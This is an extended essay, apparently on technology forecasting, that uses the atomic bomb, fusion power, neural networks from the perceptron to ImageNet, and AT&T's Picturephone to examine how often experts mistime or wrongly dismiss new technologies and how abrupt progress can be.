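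The exact figure depends on the trend used, but it stays above 3,000 years if one assumes linear instead of exponential growth or leaves out early gunpowder. The comparison also slightly understates the bomb's advantage, because AI Impacts counted the weight of the whole nuclear weapon but only the explosive filling of conventional ones.

Cost looks quite different. These are the group's estimates in 2014 dollars:

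| Explosive | Cost of the equivalent of one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with development included | $111,000 |
| 3,000 US warheads planned in 2013 | $400 |

The early bombs show no clear jump in cost-effectiveness over conventional explosives, but the data are thin. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out casings and fuses, the 2013 figure is very approximate, and there is no long run of prices against which to measure a jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a possible reason for the smooth trend in cost-effectiveness. Buyers care a great deal about cost, so engineers search hard for small savings, whereas buyers care less about power per kilogram.

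### Physics or the war

Katja Grace attributes the size of the jump mostly to physics. Nuclear reactions release something like a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and almost nothing lies in between. In *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) adds that this gap alone would not guarantee a leap. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined ones did so only narrowly, although jets could eventually go much faster. The first atomic bombs might likewise have been barely better than TNT. She argues that the chain reaction ruled this out, because below the critical mass there is no explosion at all.

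A commenter objected that very small nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about ten tons of TNT. Another replied that Grace was talking about power per kilogram. That seems right, since the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed a little over twenty kilograms and so was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts plays down the chain reaction and attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

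Reactors help test both explanations. They depend on the same fuel and threshold as the bomb, but they did not transform the price of electricity when they appeared. A power station can start small and low-powered, and the weight of its fuel doesn't matter to its customers. The bomb's effect was abrupt partly because its users wanted each aircraft to cause more destruction, which was what fission improved most.

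The war explains why the project moved so fast and cost so much. The US government first contributed $6,000, for graphite. According to *Fermi and Szilard*, the full Anglo-American project began only late in 1941 and went on to cost more than $20 billion in 2014 money. Grace puts the total at about 1 percent of one year's American output. Roughly half went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, because nobody wanted to wait to learn which was best. Other countries later built bombs for much less.

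Without the war, the bomb would probably have come later and cost less, but the first one would still have been thousands of times as powerful as TNT, because physics largely determined the size of the jump. Grace regards it as a coincidence that the discovery came just before the largest war in history, and calls her explanation speculative.

Secrecy made the bomb's arrival look even more sudden. Yudkowsky points out that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines after Hiroshima. Even Harry Truman learned what the United States was building only when he became President. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had announced in *Nature* in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons, despite Szilard's pleas to keep quiet, and Aird notes that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had their own programmes.

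### What a four-year lead was worth

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that it took about four years to make the bomb and another four for it to substantially overtake conventional explosives. By 1950, the United States had more than a hundred bombs, and he reckons that killing people with them cost about a tenth as much as firebombing. He guesses that a four-year lead amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead would not have. He presents all this as a rough understanding and asks readers to correct it.

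The real lead was four years and six weeks, ending when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States did not dominate the world in that time, and Christiano's readers disagreed about why. Some thought the country could have stopped the Soviet programme by force but chose not to. Others answered that even in 1948 it had fewer than a hundred bombs, many perhaps unusable, and could deliver them only in slow bombers that the new jet fighters could shoot down. One of these sceptics thought the case a bad analogy for AI, because factories took years to build bombs in quantity, while anyone can copy a finished program.

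The sceptics have the stronger argument about the first years of the American nuclear monopoly. The atomic bomb was the most abrupt jump in explosive power on record, but it did not immediately give the United States control of events, because the country also needed enriched material, trained crews and aircraft that could get through to their targets.

### Fusion: the same physics, seventy years late

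Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The United States exploded its first full-scale fusion device in November 1952, little more than seven years after the first atomic bomb. Many physicists expected fusion power stations to follow. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the United Nations' first conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

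In January 1958 British scientists announced promising results from a machine called ZETA. Cockcroft, who now ran the laboratory, told reporters he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons ZETA gave off came from fusion in a hot gas. Within months his staff found the neutrons came from a few fast particles striking others, much like the collisions Rutherford had discussed in 1933.

Like fission, controlled fusion releases far more energy than the same weight of chemical fuel and has a threshold. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer in the same British programme, worked out how hot, dense and well insulated the fuel must be for the reactions to yield more energy than it takes to sustain them. The Chicago team could pass their threshold at room temperature by piling up enough pure material, but fusion fuel has to reach about a hundred million degrees and stay together. For decades, researchers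 found another way for the heat to escape with each new machine they built.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than reached the target. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so Rutherford's objection about the energy needed to produce the beam still applied.

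By October 2026 nobody had sold electricity from a fusion plant. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, was supposed to produce its first plasma in 2016, and its managers now expect to run it on full-strength fuel starting in 2039. Private companies promise earlier dates. Helion, an American firm, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. If it delivers on time, fusion power will arrive 53 years later than Bhabha predicted.

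## Neural networks: promised too early, then written off

In July 1958, the United States Navy showed reporters in Washington a computer program that learned, after about fifty attempts, to tell left from right. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed it and called the design a perceptron. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book about the perceptron's limits, and many researchers concluded that the whole approach was finished. They were wrong, since neural networks descended from the perceptron now run nearly everything that people call AI, though the enthusiasts were decades early.

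### What Rosenblatt promised

According to the Times, within about a year the Navy would have a first perceptron that could read and write, at a cost of about $100,000. Later ones would recognise people, call out their names, and instantly translate speech in one language into speech or writing in another. The report gave a date only for the first machine.

Rosenblatt's team demonstrated that machine, the Mark I, in 1960. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a grid of 400 light sensors that filled a room. The machine could learn to tell letters apart, but it could not read or write. Devices that recognise faces and translate speech reached ordinary people in the 2010s, more than fifty years after the announcement.

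Rosenblatt (1961) blamed the newspapers for some of the hostility that followed, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and citing a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. But he had encouraged them in his laboratory's magazine, where he told readers that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). The Mark I, however, needed a person to tell it whether each answer was right.

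### A weighted sum and a threshold

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert explain the principle with a seesaw. Suppose it has seven evenly spaced places for pebbles, numbered from the left, with the pivot under the fourth. A pebble in place 7 counts +3, one in place 6 counts +2, and so on down to −3 for place 1. With pebbles in places 1, 6 and 7, the total is −3 + 2 + 3 = 2, which is above zero, so the seesaw tips to the right.

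A perceptron makes a decision in the same way:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t, otherwise 0

Each *x* is a piece of evidence, such as whether a patch of the picture is dark. Each *w* is a weight, which may be negative, and *t* is the threshold. In the Mark I, 512 units each took signals from up to 40 of the light sensors, and the machine added up the units' outputs using weights it could adjust.

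To train the perceptron, an operator showed it a pattern and gave it the correct answer. If it had output 0 and should have output 1, it raised the weights on the active units, and in the opposite case it lowered them. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights would do a task, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky didn't believe this at first. When it turned out to be true, he began to worry about tasks for which no such weights exist.

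Rosenblatt worried about the limits of his machines too. He wrote in 1962 that the simplest ones compared figures by how much they overlapped, so they treated a square on the left of the picture and a square on the right as having nothing in common.

### Exclusive-or

The smallest task that defeats a single perceptron has two inputs. The output should be 1 if exactly one of them is on, and 0 if both are on or both are off. Logicians call this exclusive-or. The weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions:

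- neither input on, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on, output 1: w₁ > t
- only the second on, output 1: w₂ > t
- both on, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first condition means that *t* is not negative, so 2t is at least as large as t. So w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

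Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It is called a hidden unit because it connects only to other units. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives an example. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. It then sends −2 to the output, which also receives each input directly with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. If one input is on, the output receives a total of 1 and comes on. If both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

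People often credit Minsky and Papert with discovering this limit, but the engineer J. K. Hawkins had described both the problem and the remedy in a 1961 review. By then specialists knew that a network with enough hidden units could compute any logical function. They could work out the weights by hand for two inputs, but they had no reliable rule for training a large network.

### What the theorems covered

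Minsky and Papert proved much more general results than this. They assumed that each unit feeding the final sum takes input from only a small part of the picture. Without a restriction like this, the question is trivial, because one unit could do the whole task and pass on the answer.

One task was parity, deciding whether the number of black squares in a picture is odd or even. They proved that a perceptron can do this only if at least one unit takes input from every square. Another task was connectedness, deciding whether all the black parts form a single piece. For a picture of 100 by 100 squares, this requires units that each take input from many hundreds of squares, so the units are no longer local in any useful sense.

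Their short proof for units that each see only a small circle starts with a long figure in two separate pieces. A certain change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. For the perceptron to answer correctly, each change alone must push the total above the threshold. No unit sees both ends, so making both changes pushes the total higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

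They also proved that a task can be impractical even when suitable weights exist. For some patterns, the training time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points in the picture. For others, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is so great that no simple analogue device could store both for a picture of more than about twenty points.

These are all proofs that one method cannot do something, and Minsky and Papert took care not to claim that no machine could. They said it would not be hard to build machines that recognised these patterns. An ordinary computer can test connectedness by marking one black square, then its black neighbours, then theirs, until it finds no more. If any black squares remain unmarked, the figure is in more than one piece. Simon Newcomb had similarly restricted his law about flying machines to enlarged copies of one model, but he then forgot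 the restriction.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people fail at the same tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and readers could hardly tell which was which. This is a good answer if the aim is to imitate human perception, as Rosenblatt's was, but it would not have reassured a sponsor who wanted a useful machine.

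### The guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert had proved almost nothing about networks in which several layers of weights can change. Near the end of the book, they stated their "intuitive judgement that the extension [to such networks] is sterile". In the same passage, they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in these networks.

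Garson O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The remark was wrong, but Minsky and Papert labelled it as a guess and said what would refute it, which is more than Newcomb or Rutherford did. They also thought that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims in the early days of computing had been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

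They had some evidence for their guess, since the best groups in the field had tried to train networks with several layers and failed. Rosenblatt (1963) edited a report that includes a paper on learning in perceptrons with more layers, but he still had no efficient rule for training them. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute never found one either. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, told Olazaran that his group tried repeatedly: "I couldn't imagine anything to do it, any way to do it." Yudkowsky thinks most expert forecasts of "fifty years" come from this experience, but Widrow made no forecast from it. He moved to adaptive filters, which use the same learning rule as his networks, and telephone engineers later used them to cancel echoes.

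The belief that all neural networks were finished went well beyond the guess. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert complained that his colleagues had taken the book as proof that such networks were "universally bad", when more than half of it described surprising things perceptrons could do. Minsky had sounded less regretful in a 1981 interview, where he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

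Most of the people who dismissed neural networks believed that machines could be intelligent and were trying to build such machines by another method. In that method, now called symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Its supporters also promised too much too soon. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

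### Who stopped the money

Neural networks were already losing funding before *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for ending it, was published in 1969. In 1989, Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, who told him that the field was in trouble by the mid-1960s. The Stanford Research Institute's project ran out of money in 1966, and Widrow gave up on neural networks at about the same time. The Stanford group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the programming language of symbolic AI, then built a well-known robot called Shakey.

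Rosenblatt carried on, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said his office could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never attracted funding on that scale, and Denicoff was certain that this was already clear well before the book came out. A colleague at Cornell also blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 required the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

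The book's arguments could still have done damage before 1969, because they were already circulating. Minsky and Rosenblatt had argued at conferences since the late 1950s, and audience members remembered their quarrels as a spectator sport. Minsky and Papert began the book in about 1963. Papert later admitted that they did so partly because they thought money and effort were being wasted on perceptrons. Olazaran believes that the book was a last push against perceptrons, and that Minsky and Papert's criticisms had already had a significant effect by the mid-1960s.

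Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the official story, in which the field had to abandon neural networks, took hold because it helped to make symbolic AI legitimate. In his thesis he writes that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling. He is persuasive about the extension of that criticism from single-layer machines to all neural networks, since no theorem supported it. His account of the decline itself is less persuasive, because three groups had failed to train networks with several layers, and that failure would have discouraged researchers whoever was winning the argument. His witnesses were also recalling events more than twenty years later, when neural networks had become fashionable again.

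### A training rule for hidden units

In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described a method called back-propagation in *Nature*. The network produces an answer, and the program measures the error. The program then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next example.

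The calculation uses the chain rule from calculus. Suppose a hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of 2, and its output rises by 0.25 times any increase in its input. If one of its inputs is on, raising that input's weight by 0.01 raises the signal reaching the output by 0.01 × 0.25 × 2, or 0.005. The program can therefore calculate how much a weight deep inside the network contributed to the mistake.

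This does not work with the threshold units of the 1960s. A small change in a weight usually leaves a unit's output unchanged and occasionally flips it from 0 to 1, so the output doesn't show whether the change was a slight improvement. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. Their networks learned exclusive-or after several hundred passes through the four cases.

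The method was not guaranteed to find the best weights, or even good ones. Researchers in the 1960s had wanted a rule as dependable as the one for a single layer, and Minsky and Papert had written of a convergence theorem, but such a theorem turned out to be unnecessary.

Much of the mathematics was old. The engineer Henry Kelley had published a closely related calculation for planning flight paths in 1960, and Paul Werbos proposed using the method for neural networks in the 1970s. The "sterile" guess therefore looks more like what Clarke called a failure of nerve than a failure of imagination, although few AI researchers read the field where the relevant papers appeared.

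In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. Their doubt was defensible for about twenty years. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcode digits with an error rate of about 5 percent. Training used 7,291 examples and took three days on a workstation. Banks later used the network's successors to read cheques. But networks with many layers were hard to train, and neural networks went out of fashion a second time during the 1990s, as many researchers moved to simpler methods with better mathematical guarantees.

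### The 2012 competition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began publishing in 2009. For an annual competition, the organisers supplied about 1.2 million of the pictures, sorted into a thousand categories. An entrant's program could make five guesses about each new picture, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Winner's method |
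|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by people |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by people |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural network |

The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, whose network had eight layers of adjustable weights. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2 percent. The jump was a smaller break from the earlier trend than its reputation suggests. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, and it now fell by 10.5. That equals a little over four years of progress at the earlier rate, or about six if one compares proportional reductions. A trend based on two competitions is weak evidence, but neither figure is close to the thousands of years that AI Impacts calculated for the atomic bomb. The result mattered mainly because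 competitors copied the method almost at once and kept improving it.

Large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, came from the same approach. Most of them use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 600,000 times as much computation to train as the 2012 network. Minsky and Papert had reported that making perceptrons larger and running them longer seldom helped much, but doing so helped a great deal once networks had more layers, a rule for training every layer, and enough data. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public.

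When O'Toole published his verdict in 2026, multilayer networks were writing software, translating speech and holding conversations, a good part of what the Navy had promised. Critics including LeCun still argue that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. LeCun's objection is again to a method, and he is working on an alternative.

### Could anyone have given the date?

Back-propagation was not enough without three complements: better training methods, much more data and much faster processors.

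The training methods addressed a problem that got worse as networks gained layers. The S-shaped curve that Rumelhart and his colleagues used has a slope of at most one quarter, and the backward calculation multiplies the signal by that slope at every layer. If the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its original size after ten layers, so the early layers hardly learn. Krizhevsky's network used units whose slope is 1 whenever they are on, so multiplying by the slope doesn't shrink the signal. This fix looks trivial now, but researchers adopted it widely only after 2010.

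In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's 1989 network on a laptop in about ninety seconds, instead of the original three days. Using later training methods but the same 7,291 examples, he cut the errors by about 60 percent. Some of what was missing in 1989 was therefore knowledge that people could have used on the machines they had. But slow computers were also a limit, because finding the better methods took many experiments and each one took days.

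The data depended on people who had no interest in neural networks. Li's team needed millions of photographs that people had posted on the web, and an online marketplace where it could pay workers to label them. The web did not exist in 1969, and in 1990 Tim Berners-Lee was still writing the first browser.

Krizhevsky trained his network in under a week on two graphics cards, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In a comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, a reader explains why nobody could simply have built such hardware twenty years sooner. Early computers were affordable because they reused one small arithmetic circuit for every step, while a neural network in hardware needs a great many circuits at once, and silicon was expensive. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, similarly told Olazaran he thought a large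 perceptron in the 1960s would have been pointless even if somebody had paid for it.

Of the three, only processor speed followed a trend that a forecaster could have extended. Training the 2012 network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A 1990 workstation that performed ten million a second would have needed some 1,600 years. Finishing in a week would have required a machine about 80,000 times as fast, which is a little over sixteen doublings. Those would take until about 2014 if speed doubled every eighteen months, or until about 2023 if it doubled every two years.

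A forecaster in 1990 could therefore have predicted the date to within a few years, but only by knowing how much computation the task required. Nobody knew, because nobody had trained a large enough network. Someone whose estimate was a thousand times too low would have expected the result fifteen years too soon, even with the correct doubling time. In 1969 nobody could have estimated the requirement at all, because there was no practical training rule.

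## The videophone: feasible for decades before people used it

On 7 April 1927 Herbert Hoover, then the US Secretary of Commerce, spoke by telephone from Washington to an audience in New York that could also see him. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephones, transmitted the picture and sound. The videophone worked almost from the start, unlike the neural networks of 1969, which nobody knew how to train. But some eighty years passed before large numbers of people made video calls. AT&T repeatedly expected customers too early, and its critics eventually decided that customers would never come.

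### From Hoover to the VideoPhone 2500

Hoover could hear the people in New York but could not see them. AT&T first showed reporters a two-way video system on 9 April 1930, between two of its buildings in Manhattan, according to the company journal's foreword to *The Picturephone System* (1971).

The German post office opened the first public videophone service on 1 March 1936. The two callers had to be in booths in Berlin and Leipzig at the same time. A call cost 3½ marks, about a fifteenth of the average weekly wage. The service later reached Hamburg, Nuremberg and Munich, but the post office closed it in 1940, during the war.

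AT&T exhibited its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened paid booths in New York, Chicago and Washington that June. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27 (the higher price is about $280 in 2025 money), and callers had to book in advance. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* reports that only about 70 people used the booths in the first six months. The booths had closed by 1968. Sound & Vision's *Flashback to 1964* quotes an AT&T engineer who had expected a slow start and said the company could not hope to serve ordinary homes and offices "in the near future".

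The office version launched in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970 with a call from the mayor to the chairman of Alcoa, the aluminium company. Young (2020) recounts in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones"* that the two men were about a block apart. A subscriber paid $160 a month for the first set, including thirty minutes of video calls, and 25 cents for each extra minute.

In January 1992 AT&T tried again with the VideoPhone 2500, a colour model that worked on an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,500. The company sold about 30,000, mainly outside the United States, and discontinued it in 1995.

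### The forecast and the count

AT&T projected 100,000 Picturephones on its network by 1975, according to the company's own account, quoted in BizTech Magazine (2017). Officials expected a million subscribers by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Frederic Schwarz's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology. In 1969, Julius Molnar, executive vice president of AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, predicted even wider adoption. He wrote in Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future* that before the end of the century the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication as thoroughly as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams.

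Popular accounts disagree about how many sets AT&T leased. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* (2013) gives 100 subscribers in 1973 and nine in 1977, Engadget gives about 450 sets in 1973, and PhoneArena gives about 500 subscribers at the peak. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing subscribers with sets, since one company could lease several sets. The most exact figure is a peak of 453 in early 1973.

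That fits the recollection of A. Michael Noll, an engineer who spent nearly fifteen years at Bell Labs and later did market research for AT&T. In *Videophone*, a New York Times article, Noll (1992) wrote that sales "totaled only a few hundred". The 1975 forecast was therefore more than two hundred times too high. Pittsburgh began with 38 sets, had 33 a year later, and was down to five by July 1974.

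Noll estimated that the Picturephone cost $500 million to develop. BizTech Magazine repeats that estimate for research and development between 1966 and 1973. That is more than $1 million for every Picturephone in use at the peak.

### A picture on a telephone line

The Picturephone's small black-and-white screen showed 250 lines, with about 250 distinguishable points along each, and redrew them 30 times a second:

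250 × 250 × 30 ≈ 1.9 million points a second

If each point takes eight bits, enough for 256 shades of grey, the uncompressed picture needs about 15 million bits a second. A digital voice call needs 64,000, so the picture takes more than 230 times as much capacity.

Bell Labs' engineers reduced this by transmitting how much each point differed from a slightly earlier part of the signal. Most differences were small, so three bits a point gave an acceptable picture and the total fell to about six million bits a second. Even then, one picture used the capacity of 96 voice circuits on the most suitable long-distance system Bell Labs was about to introduce, and of 400 on the microwave radio links already in use. Local calls were expensive to provide too. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, and technicians had to install equipment about every mile along the cable to restore the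 signal. Cheaper cameras and screens would not have removed those costs.

The VideoPhone 2500 didn't need the extra wires, but this limited its picture quality. It could send about 19,200 bits a second over an ordinary phone line, and it used 11,200 of those for the picture. At its top speed of ten frames a second, each frame had 1,120 bits, about as many as a computer uses to store 140 letters of text. In practice, the picture sometimes changed only once every three seconds.

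Compression was improving quickly, and an international standard for video calls had existed since 1988. But a reasonably smooth picture still needed a few hundred thousand bits a second, more than ten times what the VideoPhone 2500 had. Most homes could not get that speed until broadband spread in the 2000s. Anyone who knew the required and available speeds in 1992 could have predicted a poor picture without judging whether people wanted to be seen.

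### Nobody to call

A videophone is also useless until somebody else has one. Economists call this a network effect: each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. With *n* sets, the number of possible pairs of callers is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Pittsburgh's 33 sets in 1971 could be paired for calls in 528 ways, while 100,000 sets could have been paired in about five billion. A company adding a 34th set would have paid $160 a month to reach 33 others, when an ordinary telephone could reach more than a hundred million telephones.

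A seller can get around this by starting with a group whose members already talk to each other, as AT&T planned to do. Bell Labs expected the first customers to be large corporations with offices in different places, whose executives formed "a natural 'community'". But the service opened without long-distance calls, Invention & Technology reports, so it could not connect executives in different cities, who had more reason to use it than those who could easily meet in person.

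In 1992, AT&T advertised the VideoPhone 2500 as a way for grandparents to see distant grandchildren. *The Videophone 2500*, from NYU Poly Archives, points out that both households had to own one. A family therefore had to spend about $3,000 to start.

### "Nobody wants it"

In the abstract of his 1992 paper *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll rejected these explanations and concluded that the Picturephone's failure had little to do with technology or cost. Most people had little need to see the person they were talking to, so video added little to a telephone call and made it worse for some users.

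Noll gives his reasons in a newspaper article, which NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes at length. Callers worried about how they looked and had to stay in front of the camera, and the picture spoiled the intimacy of a voice call. AT&T's own market research had found that businesses mostly wanted to send documents and drawings, which they could now do by fax. When Noll asked lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the person at the other end, but very few wanted to be seen. Several said they would pay extra not to have video.

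Noll had himself been enamoured of the videophone and had designed the Picturephone booth in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He blamed AT&T's optimism on its managers because he thought that market researchers in a large company report only good news once senior managers have committed to a product.

Some of the evidence supports him. AT&T later cut the monthly fee to $75 and included more calls, but subscribers did not come back. Before the launch, AT&T had tested 41 sets in Westinghouse's offices in Pittsburgh and New York, and Bell Labs described the users as enthusiastic. When Westinghouse had to pay, it leased 12 sets, which still made it the largest customer.

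But neither the sales nor the lecture polls could show what people would do if video cost nothing extra and everyone they knew had it. The polls were also about telephone calls in general, and someone who would hate to be seen by an insurance salesman might still want to see a grandchild.

Robert Kraut and Robert Fish, who studied the use of video at work and at home, made a similar objection in *Prospects for video telephony* (1995), writing that Noll "overstates the case". They cited field trials in which people kept using videophones, and expected home users to make mainly routine social calls. They also thought better compression, lower costs and faster connections were removing the technical obstacles.

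In 1992 Noll claimed only that he saw no evidence of widespread demand. Schwarz turned this into a "never". Writing after another AT&T videophone had failed in 2000, he called the Picturephone the technology of the future that "always has been, always will be". He argued that people did not want to be seen and that a video image of a face could never come close enough to the real thing. He mentioned in passing that internet video calls were popular with homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley, but dismissed this as a niche. Those expatriates lived far from their families and already had computers and fast connections. Over the next decade, all three became true of a large part of the world.

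### Video on devices people already owned

Skype, an internet telephone service, added free video calls in 2006, and Apple introduced FaceTime, its video-calling program for the iPhone, in 2010. People bought computers and smartphones for other reasons, and the phones had cameras because their owners wanted to take photographs. Nobody had to buy a videophone and hope that friends would do the same, so the network effect that had worked against AT&T now helped Skype and FaceTime.

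During the pandemic in 2020, offices, schools and families suddenly needed a substitute for meeting in person. Zoom reported that its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. In Young's article, the computer scientist Chris Harrison attributes the surge to people already knowing the technology when all of society suddenly needed it. The transition took ninety years counted from the 1930 demonstration, but this thirtyfold rise took only four months because hundreds of millions of people already had the cameras, connections and software.

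Noll was still partly right about ordinary calls. Many people whose phones can make video calls use video for a relative abroad or a job interview, but make most other calls by voice or send a message instead. Many turn the camera off in long meetings, and Harrison expected widespread "Zoom fatigue" within months of the first lockdowns. Noll mistakenly inferred from people's general dislike of being seen that there were not many occasions when they would accept it.

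Besides getting the date wrong, Molnar made the opposite mistake by predicting that video would displace the voice call and the written message. It still has not done so a quarter of a century after his deadline. His less famous prediction, that video would make many business trips unnecessary, came closer to being right, though about twenty years late.

### Right about what, wrong about when

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern uses the videophone as one example of a wider pattern. In 2012 he watched his aunt talk to her daughter on FaceTime and realised that her phone was a videophone. The videophone had once been a standard example of technologists misunderstanding what people want, and people used to explain its failure by asking who would put on make-up to answer a call. Gwern concludes that the early machines "simply weren't good enough".

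Gwern's main evidence is *The Media Lab*, Stewart Brand's 1988 book about a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rereading it about thirty years later, he found that the researchers had foreseen broadband and pocket computers remarkably well. But their timing was often off by years, and few of the people in the book made fortunes from their ideas. General Magic had almost the same vision of small touchscreen devices in 1989, yet Apple and Google made most of the money from smartphones.

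Gwern thinks forecasters can foresee a technology long before anyone can use it, but cannot predict when the last bottleneck will be removed. By the time the right moment is obvious, he argues, somebody else has already acted. He therefore recommends backing a variety of projects and returning to old failures when conditions change. AT&T returned to the videophone in 1970 and 1992 and lost money both times, so the advice only works if somebody checks that the original obstacle has gone. Sometimes nobody checks for years. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, claimed that somebody could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

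In *Picturephone and the information age*, the historian Kenneth Lipartito (2003) also saw the project as more than a commercial failure. He wrote that after such a failure "others continue along the same road", but neither he nor Gwern shows how often those others succeed. Gwern judged the Media Lab's ideas by reading about them, without scoring every prediction, and ideas that came true are easier to recognise in an old book than ideas that didn't.

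In his 1992 article, Noll listed four "past blunders" that companies kept reviving: picturephones, direct satellite broadcasting, two-way cable television, and videotex, which put pages of text on a screen at home. Satellite television had millions of American subscribers by the end of the decade. Cable companies began selling two-way internet connections over their television lines, and people came to use the web for what videotex was meant to do. All four ideas succeeded within about thirty years, though mostly as different products from those that had failed. Companies had kept reviving these four because they looked promising, so the list is weak evidence about ideas that everyone abandoned.

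## Larger samples: how often forecasts missed their dates, and how often progress jumped

People who cite flight, nuclear energy or the videophone in the debate about AI already know how the forecasts turned out. Michael Aird objected that Ord and Yudkowsky had probably not picked their examples of mistaken denials at random, and the same objection applies to critics who cite technologies that arrived late, such as the videophone. These cases show that both kinds of error happen, but measuring how often requires collecting forecasts without first looking at the outcomes, then grading all of them. A few researchers have done this, and AI Impacts has done something similar for sudden jumps in performance.

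### What four misses can show

Experts who are right 99 percent of the time would still make ten mistakes in 1,000 confident dismissals, so a writer looking for four mistakes could easily find them. In a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird says he would think differently about four forecasts drawn at random. If experts were right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. If they were right 1 percent of the time, it would be 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent.

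One reader replied that small samples can be very informative, since someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot by weighing one. Aird agreed, but thought the way people choose a sample matters more here than its size. He also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all drawn on the same four cases. They may have influenced one another, but Aird thought the overlap might also be weak evidence that clear-cut blunders by experts are hard to find, though he had not searched for others.

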